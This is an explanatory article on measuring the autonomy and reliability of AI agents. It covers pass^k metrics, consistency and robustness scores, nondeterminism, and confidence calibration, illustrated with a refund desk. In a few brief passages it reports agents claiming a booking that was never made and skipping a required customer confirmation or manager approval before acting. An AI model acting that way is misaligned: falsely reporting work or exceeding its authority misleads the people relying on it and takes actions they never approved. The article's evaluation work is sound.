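# When Greater Autonomy Makes AI Agents Reliable, and When It Does Not

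## What do autonomy and reliability mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model picks again. On its own, a language model only produces text; the loop lets that text change a file, send an email or alter an order in a shop's database. Companies often describe such agents as autonomous, meaning roughly that they do a job by themselves. Reliability is whether they do the job properly, and whether they would do it properly again tomorrow. People use both words loosely, which causes a good deal of disagreement about agents.

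### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent should tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, then process the return.

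At the start, the model receives the shop's written policy, a list of tools and the customer's first message. A tool is a function, such as looking up an order or returning items, that the model can call by writing the function's name and the details it needs. The model has no other access to the database. The policy requires an identity check, so a sensible first action is to ask for an email address, or a name and zip code. The customer answers, the model calls the lookup tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. More lookups show that the order has arrived and what everything cost. The model then tells the customer the two amounts, waits for an explicit yes, and calls the return tool.

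Nobody wrote that order of steps into a program. Each action depends on everything that has happened so far. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formally describe an agent as a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. Because the rule gives probabilities, the agent can handle the same request differently on different days.

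The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and loop. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start, and the trajectory is the sequence of actions in that run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

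Yao and colleagues therefore grade the database. A run passes if the final records match the one correct result and the messages to the customer contain the required figures, whatever steps the agent took. They acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. The grading does catch other mistakes. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat, and GPT-4o processed one exchange first without mentioning that the shop allows only one per order.

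### Agents and fixed workflows

To handle refunds without an agent, a shop's programmer could fix the steps in advance (identify the customer, fetch the order, check that it has arrived, ask for confirmation, pay) and use a language model only to read and write the messages. This is commonly called a workflow. The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024. *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

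The definition caught on partly because people had agreed so little on what "agent" meant. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating one and sticking to it. Researchers still use the same distinction. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also separates structured workflows from autonomous agents, but its own system doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it keeps a pool of ready-made workflows and learns which one to pick for each query. The freedom to plan therefore comes in degrees, and a shop might fix the identity check in code but leave the choice of remedy to the model.

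A workflow that sends each message down either a "returns" branch or an "exchanges" branch would handle half of Mei Davis's request and might never compare the two amounts. An agent can notice that her two wishes conflict, but it can also go wrong in a way that no programmer wrote, as GPT-4o did with the keyboard. Anthropic advises using workflows where a task is well defined and predictability matters, and agents where nobody can predict how many steps the task will take. This judgment comes from working with customers rather than from a controlled comparison, but it is a reasonable place to start.

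### Three kinds of independence

People use "autonomy" to mean three different things. Planning freedom is how far the agent, rather than its designer, decides which steps to take. Unattended running is how long the agent works before a person checks on it. Authority to act covers the actions that take effect without anyone's approval.

An AI agent's autonomy and reliability can vary independently. One example starts with a refund desk where code fixes the steps and an employee watches every conversation and approves every payment.

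If an agent that chooses its own steps replaces the code and the employee's role stays the same, only planning freedom increases. OpenAI's developer documentation describes this arrangement, in which the model can still decide that an order needs canceling, "but the run pauses until you approve or reject it".

The shop could instead keep the fixed steps and let the system work through five hundred requests overnight, leaving the payments in a queue for the morning. The only change is that the system runs unattended. Many mistakes could build up in the queue overnight, but no money would have left the shop.

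Alternatively, the agent could follow the same fixed steps, with the employee still watching, but issue any refund under $100 immediately. This changes only the agent's authority, and the employee now sees some mistakes after the customer has the money.

Autonomy comes in more than one kind, so a claim that it makes agents unreliable should specify which kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users still watched the agent, and they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

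The same study measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These times don't measure how difficult the tasks were, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and a slow one can spend an hour on something trivial.

A rule limiting an agent's authority can be enforced in code or only stated in words. In the τ-bench shop, the software rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. The written policy also requires the agent to get an explicit yes, but the return tool works without one, so the agent can skip the question even though it has no authority to do so.

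That gap can matter a great deal in ordinary office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day among colleagues played by other language models. In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. It must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The best agent tested, which ran on the model Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, did everything right in one of three runs but offered the airtime without that agreement in the other two. The email program had no way to block the offer, and a later correction did not undo it.

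### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by independence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. ARC uses a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by what is left for the user to do. That paper's example is a research report, but the scale also fits a refund desk if we treat a shop clerk as the user.

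| Level | The user's role | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the request and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the clerk's views; the clerk can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or a payment needs a signature |
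| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 or 2 because its developers require it to consult someone, and a weak one can operate at level 5 if the job is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little agency.

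This seems right, but the ladder combines features that can vary separately, as the refund desk shows. Between levels 3 and 4, the agent stops asking for comments on its plan and also contacts the user less often. A fixed workflow that pays refunds all night, with no way for anyone to step in, looks like level 5 judging by the user's role, yet it plans nothing. Another ladder, included in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), combines independence with range of ability. It starts with a system that can do a single automated task and ends with one that does all tasks without oversight.

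Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, say that autonomy remains vaguely defined, and they propose a way to measure it. They break each task into steps and use the number of steps as its complexity. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it still succeeds, without human help, at or above a chosen rate. Suppose the shop sets the rate at 80%. If an agent completes 90% of three-step refunds, 82% of six-step refunds and 60% of longer ones, its autonomy is six.

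This definition makes reliability, or at least a success rate, part of autonomy. An agent that fails too often on long tasks does not count as autonomous on them, no matter how long its owner leaves it running. This is useful for deciding which tasks to hand over, and Wang and colleagues suggest splitting a task into smaller ones when it turns out to be too complex. But it is nearly pointless to ask whether greater autonomy yields good results when the definition already makes the answer mostly yes. The question is worth asking only if autonomy means what people allow an agent to do.

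Feng and colleagues do not fully separate the two ideas either. To measure an agent's level, they propose running it with no help, then adding increasing human involvement until it passes a threshold of success. The resulting level depends on how good the agent is, even though the ladder was supposed to leave that out.

### Two agents that both score 60%

Wang and colleagues' number is also limited because it is based on an average over tasks of similar complexity, and very different agents can have the same average.

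Suppose the shop receives ten types of refund request in equal numbers. Agent A always handles six types correctly and always fails on the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of handling any request correctly, so both agents get 60% of requests right on average.

Agent A is the better choice for a shop that wants to handle refunds without supervising the agent. The shop can give A the six types of request it handles correctly and send the other four to staff. To do this, the shop has to know which types A gets wrong and recognize them as they arrive, but it can learn this because A fails on the same types each time. B can fail on any type of request, so staff would have to check every refund, which involves much of the work of handling it themselves.

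B suits someone who can retry and can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests. If B's runs are independent, three tries will produce at least one success about 94% of the time on any problem, while A will never succeed on four sorts of problem. The programmer can discard failed attempts, but the shop cannot, because one may already have sent money to the wrong card.

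Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. B is the more capable of the two by that standard, because it can do everything on the list, but it is also the one that nobody should leave to handle money unsupervised.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. Barres and colleagues ran each of their 100 workday tasks three times, and the best agent passed 68.2% of the time on a single run. With that average, an agent like A would pass the same 68.2% of tasks in all three runs, while an agent like B would pass about 32% of tasks all three times and about 97% at least once. The best agent actually passed 50.0% of tasks all three times (a measure researchers write as pass^3) and 84.0% at least once. It failed 16% of tasks in every run and passed the remaining 34% in some runs but not others.

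Two agents can also succeed at least once on the same share of tasks but differ in how consistently they succeed. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incomplete or unclear instructions. In one set of tasks, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of the tasks, but GLM-5.3 succeeded all three times on 31.3% and GPT-Sol on 25.5%.

How much supervision an agent needs depends on whether its failures are concentrated in certain types of task or spread across all of them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out that someone still has to supervise an automation that works four times in five. The paper tested agents on recurring office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. One agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked through typed commands, succeeded 78.7% of the time. If its failures had been scattered at random, it would have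 completed all ten cases for about 9% of the types of task. It did so for 40.6%, so its failures were concentrated in certain types. Agents of this design did best on well-specified jobs such as filing catalog requests. They never completed all ten cases in any category that required reading or computing a value on the screen.

### What else reliability requires

Consistency alone does not make an agent reliable, because an agent can be consistently bad. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares two older systems that solved 25% and 26% of their tasks. On the paper's measure of how consistently an agent behaves from task to task, the first scored 0.814 and the second 0.071.

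In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) identify four parts of reliability, based on how aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people approach it. Consistency, the part that separates A from B, is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Robustness is whether the agent copes when conditions change, such as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or the database returns its fields in a different order. Predictability is whether the shop can use the agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds to check. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much damage the failures do. Paying a stranger is worse than turning down a valid refund, but a success rate counts each as one failure.

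Agent A might do badly on any of the last three. Its perfect record on six kinds of request may depend on customers phrasing them in the usual way, and it may fail on the other four by paying out too much.

How much an agent's reliability matters depends on how independently it acts. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions before using them catches many of the errors, and Rabanser and colleagues say this is why coding assistants are widely used despite being far from dependable. When an agent runs a shop's desk unattended and can issue payments, nobody checks its output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

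## How is consistency measured when an agent repeats the same task?

The two refund agents from the previous section, A and B, both handle 60% of requests correctly. To tell them apart, a tester has to give each agent the same request several times, with a fresh start each time, and count the successes for each request. Researchers turn these counts into several scores, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

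### At least once, or every time

The simplest score, pass@1, is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, comes from programming research. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave a better way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when any of a hundred attempts could count. Consistency matters more for an agent that serves a shop's customers, who don't get a hundred attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench to measure whether an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts.

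Agent A fails on the same types of request every time, so its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 60%. Agent B can fail on any request, with a 60% chance of success each time, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same quantities for real programming agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from open-source software projects, with automated tests to grade the agents' fixes. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), and ran each combination ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Two of their agents appear below alongside A and B.

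| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 8% | 60% | 99% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |

Devstral-2 is much more like A than like B. DeepSWE-preview solves fewer than half as many tasks on all five of five attempts as it solves on average.

Whether an agent appears to have improved can also depend on which score is used. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after a round of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success, on a set of simulated business tasks called Thinkingbox. The training raised pass@1 in all five business settings, most of all in banking support, where it went from 47.9% to 62.4%. Pass^k also rose noticeably, but there was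 no statistically significant difference in pass@5 and almost no difference in pass@20. The training mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do some of the time.

### Estimating the scores from a few runs

A tester never knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, only that c of n runs succeeded. The standard estimates for one task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

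pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. The second takes the share in which every run failed and subtracts it from one. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Many people estimate pass^k with (c/n)^k instead, which tends to overestimate it. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs (c = 4, n = 5) and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 0.40. The shortcut gives 0.8³, or 0.51, because it samples runs with replacement and can count the same success three times.

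A smaller case shows that this is a real bias. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, its true pass^2 is 0.25. A tester who runs the task twice will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. For these outcomes, the shortcut gives 0, 0.25 and 1, a weighted average of 0.375. The proper formula gives 0, 0 and 1, which averages to the true 0.25. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, raising a number to a power exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives underestimates for the same reason, and Chen and colleagues warned against it in 2021.

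*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced Thinkingbox, ran 507 tasks 20 times each. It justifies using the pass^k shortcut on the grounds that the proper formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. This is a weak reason, because the average needs those zeros to be correct. With 20 runs and k = 5, a task with four successes gets 0.0003 from the shortcut, so counting it as zero changes almost nothing. A task with ten successes gets 0.031 from the shortcut and 0.016 from the proper formula, a much larger difference.

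The proper formula gives estimates that vary widely when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight straight successes. With nine successes out of ten, the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Ten runs of one task provide very little information about pass^8, and the estimate becomes useful only when k is well below n or when the tester averages over many tasks.

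All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes testers who run a coding agent once and use the number of test cases as n. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is one failed run, and it does not show what the agent would do on a second attempt. Runs would also not be independent if the agent kept notes from one to the next.

### Why the headline average is not enough

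Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, because raising an agent's published success rate to the power k can give the wrong answer. For agents A and B, the calculation gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. This is correct for agent B, but the correct figure for agent A is 60%.

Raising an agent's average success rate to the kth power understates its consistency when some tasks are easier than others. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.2% of the time on average, and 0.612⁸ is about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of just under 25%. For Devstral-2, the same calculation predicts a pass^5 of 10%, but the measured value was 49.1%. Both agents almost never failed on many of the tasks, which keeps pass^k up even when k is large. The calculation therefore has to raise each task's success rate to the kth power before averaging across tasks.

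*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate an agent's consistency from its average success rate. Agent A scores 1 on this ratio and agent B scores 0.36. However, the ratio still depends partly on the average. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.81, even though its failed runs would be no easier to predict than B's.

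### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a score that is higher when an agent gets the same result each time, whether that result is success or failure. For each task, they take the observed success rate p̂ and compute (2p̂ − 1)², then average over tasks. A task the agent always completes or always fails gets 1, and a task it completes half the time gets 0. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2p − 1)².

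In one example, an airline's agent approves a refund for three of five identical requests and denies the other two. Its consistency score on that request is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

With few runs, this score is too generous to erratic agents. Suppose an agent decides every refund by flipping a fair coin, so that its score should be 0, and a tester runs each task five times. The possible results are:

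| Successes in five runs | Probability | (2p̂ − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so pure chance would produce a score of roughly 0.2 on their scale. In general, the measured score is expected to exceed the true score by 4p(1 − p)/K, where K is the number of runs per task. With five runs per task, Agent B would score 0.23 on average, although its true score is 0.04, while A would correctly score 1. The bias therefore understates the difference between erratic and steady agents.

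The bias is easy to remove. If U is the share of all pairs of runs of the same task in which both runs succeed or both fail, then 2U − 1 is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, and the coin flipper scores exactly 0 on average.

An agent that performs badly can still get a high consistency score. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs.

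### Actions and costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways and call both trajectory consistency.

The first score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. It takes each type's share of the actions in a run, then compares every pair of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of proportions. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The score is one minus the average divergence.

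The second compares the order of the actions. It takes the Levenshtein distance between two sequences (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. The score is again one minus the average.

Suppose one run at the refund desk looks up the customer, the order and the product, and then makes the return. A second run looks up the product before the order. The two runs use each action equally often, so they score 1 for frequency. Two of the four steps need replacing to turn one sequence into the other, so they score 0.5 for order. A third run that looks up the order twice and never looks up the product scores 0.84 for frequency against the first run, and 0.75 for order. The third run therefore gets a higher order score than the second, even though it may have skipped something important and the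 second run's swap was harmless.

Resource consistency measures how steady an agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls is across runs. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and raise e to the negative of the result, so that perfectly steady use scores 1. In their example, a data analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. Those two runs alone would score about 0.4. The measure includes only successful runs, because an agent that gives up early uses little only because it didn't finish the task.

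### Why identical runs differ

A language model scores every token that could come next, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Even when the temperature is set to zero and the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer.

The trouble starts when computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this happening with sums as simple as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Similarly, a calculator that keeps only three digits and rounds after each step gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first.

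Rounding makes runs differ only when the computer adds numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that this order depends on how many requests the server processes together. Providers group many users' requests into batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, when the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first.

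For a chatbot, that might change a word, but an agent acts on what it has written and then reads the result. Bjarnason and colleagues followed two temperature-zero runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. The model then planned to search for the relevant class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

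Setting the temperature to zero mostly delayed the point at which runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero. The overall scores were no steadier. On the other scaffold, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the 500 tasks across the ten attempts at temperature zero. Some models don't let users set the temperature, and Rabanser and colleagues had to leave the reasoning models in their study at the providers' defaults.

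The agent's surroundings also vary. A tool may respond slowly, or a website may have changed since the last run. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording differs from run to run. Strictly speaking, a changed website changes the test conditions, so a tester who wants to measure consistency alone should use saved copies of the pages.

### How many runs are enough?

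The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. When the aim is to tell which of two agents is better on a fixed set of tasks, the main problem is that scores vary between runs. In the SWE-bench experiments, an agent's score on the whole set typically varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points then takes about nine runs of every task for each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They match the standard formula n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ², where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the improvement. Under this formula, detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs, while detecting a 5-point improvement takes only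 two runs.

To predict how an agent will do on new tasks, more runs soon stop helping, and the tester needs more tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

(τ² + q/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and q is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

A simulation of 20 tasks, with 20 runs each and an average score of 48%, illustrates this. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate pieces of evidence gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% range of roughly 43% to 53%. The correct standard error is 0.073, which gives a range of about 34% to 63%. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would only reduce the standard error to about 0.07. The formula also assumes that the 20 tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will face, and more runs can't correct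 for a badly chosen sample.

A shop might instead want to know whether it can trust an agent with one kind of refund. This takes far more runs than people tend to expect. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Twenty successes out of twenty rule out a rate below about 86%. To show that the rate is at least 99%, the shop would need 299 successes without a failure.

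So far, researchers have mostly chosen between testing many tasks and doing many runs of each task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each combination it tested 52 times on a single task and graded the quality of each result on a continuous scale. This shows how good and how bad the results on one task can be much better than ten runs of each SWE-bench task can, but it can't show whether results on other tasks would vary as much.

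### Testing for consistency

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) puts these measurements into a more general framework. Its basic quantity is the average similarity over all pairs of outputs, a U-statistic. The similarity measure can be any that ranges from 0 to 1. If it is 1 when two runs both pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise, the average is the pairwise agreement U from the fix above.

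One method compares trajectories using a kernel, a similarity function whose mathematical properties make it possible to compare whole groups of runs. One group uses the original prompt, and the other uses a changed prompt or environment. The method adds the average similarity within the first group to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the change doesn't affect how the agent behaves, the result should be about zero.

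One study tested GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold on programming, data and function-calling tasks, with three runs per prompt. When only the wording of the instructions changed, pass-or-fail agreement stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90. Bigger changes did more harm. For example, when the problem description was moved into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to search, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 25%. It still chose similar actions but in a quite different order, scoring 0.93 for action frequency and 0.55 for order.

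The framework is more careful than earlier scores, but its tests don't quite measure whether an agent repeats itself. The output test starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly consistent, which a single disagreement disproves. Nearly every agent will fail it, so the size of the score is more informative than the verdict. The trajectory test detects a change in behavior between two prompts, not variation between runs under the same prompt, so an agent that behaves erratically in the same way under both gets a result near zero.

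One of their results mixes up robustness and consistency in the narrow sense. When they switched the data format of the function-calling tasks from JSON to XML, the Kimi-K2 agent wrote broken XML, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%. Its agreement score was 0.345. Runs that nearly all fail agree with each other almost perfectly, so the low score must come from comparing them with the JSON runs. The score reflects poor robustness, and we can learn almost nothing from it about consistency in the narrow sense.

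### Does the route matter if the result is right?

Rabanser and colleagues include trajectory consistency in their overall score, but they accept that some users should leave it out. A company that has to audit or undo an agent's work benefits if the agent does things the same way each time, but someone using an agent to brainstorm does not.

For the refund desk, most of the variation is harmless, such as whether the agent looks up the product or the order first. But the agent must check the customer's identity before it reveals anything and get an explicit yes before it makes the return. It's better to test for these steps directly than to rely on trajectory consistency, because an agent that never asks for confirmation can still get a perfect score.

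The scores can also miss important differences. In the Django example, both runs began with a search in the same tool and differed only in where they searched, so a comparison by type of action would treat those first steps as identical. Raj and colleagues ran into this problem and call for measures that compare the contents of each command. They also suggest giving more weight to differences late in a run, because an agent is often still gathering information at the start. That's a sensible rule of thumb, but the Django runs diverged at the first search, and only one recovered.

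Making an agent less random can also reduce how many tasks it solves. On the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

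## How well do agents hold up when conditions change, and is reliability improving?

Giving an agent the same refund request several times under the same conditions shows how erratic it is, but a shop's conditions keep changing. Customers word their requests differently, the payment service times out, and an update renames a field in the order database. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well 15 models perform under such changes, in a study that measured all four parts of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. That conclusion is partly well supported and partly a result of how they built their score.

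### The design of the study

Each of the four parts corresponds to an established practice in safety engineering. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to do the same thing every time, and car makers test what happens when a sensor fails. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong. The US aviation authority addresses severity with a target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

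Engineers in these fields usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues instead measured several kinds of behavior separately, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, what mix of tasks it will face, or what its operating conditions are.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked through two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which can require web searches, code and several kinds of file. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, an agent changes and cancels bookings under a written policy, much like the refund agent in the shop. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

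Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. It then did five rewordings of each task, a version with faulty tools, and a version with altered data formats. After finishing a task, it also rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

### Faults, formats and rephrased requests

The robustness score is a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

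An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 72% after a change scores 0.9 (72/80). Scores are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under the changed conditions.

The fault test interfered with 20% of tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and rate limits. The format test renamed fields such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and changed 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words.

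Agents coped much better with the faults than with the rewording. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, averages each agent's scores over the two sets of tasks. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on faults, but only two did on rewording, where the lowest score was 0.76. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions, while an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

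The fault test was very mild, which may partly explain the surprising result that typos did more harm than broken servers. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A fault reaches the agent on about 2% of calls, so an agent that makes ten calls has roughly a one in five chance of seeing one. High scores on this test are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a payment service that is down all afternoon.

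The wording test has the opposite problem, because some rewordings change the task. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewritten version names Paris, which removes a step. Another example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, no longer says that a passenger's three bags are checked. The paper describes a filter for stray formatting and very short rewrites, but no check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to GPT-4o's rewrites rather than the agents. The rewritten airline requests can't have been too badly garbled, though, since GPT-5.5 handled them as well as the originals.

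### Whether confidence is any guide

An agent that makes mistakes is easier to use if it gives some warning of them. The study measures this in three ways.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The tester groups the tasks by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from one. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. By the usual convention, a tie counts as half, so an agent that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure).

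Suppose two refund agents each get seven out of ten requests right. The first reports 90% confidence on six requests and gets five of them right, then reports 50% confidence on the other four and gets two right. The second reports 70% confidence on all ten.

| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 50% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Always says 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

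The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. With the first agent, they could check the four doubtful requests and find two of the three mistakes.

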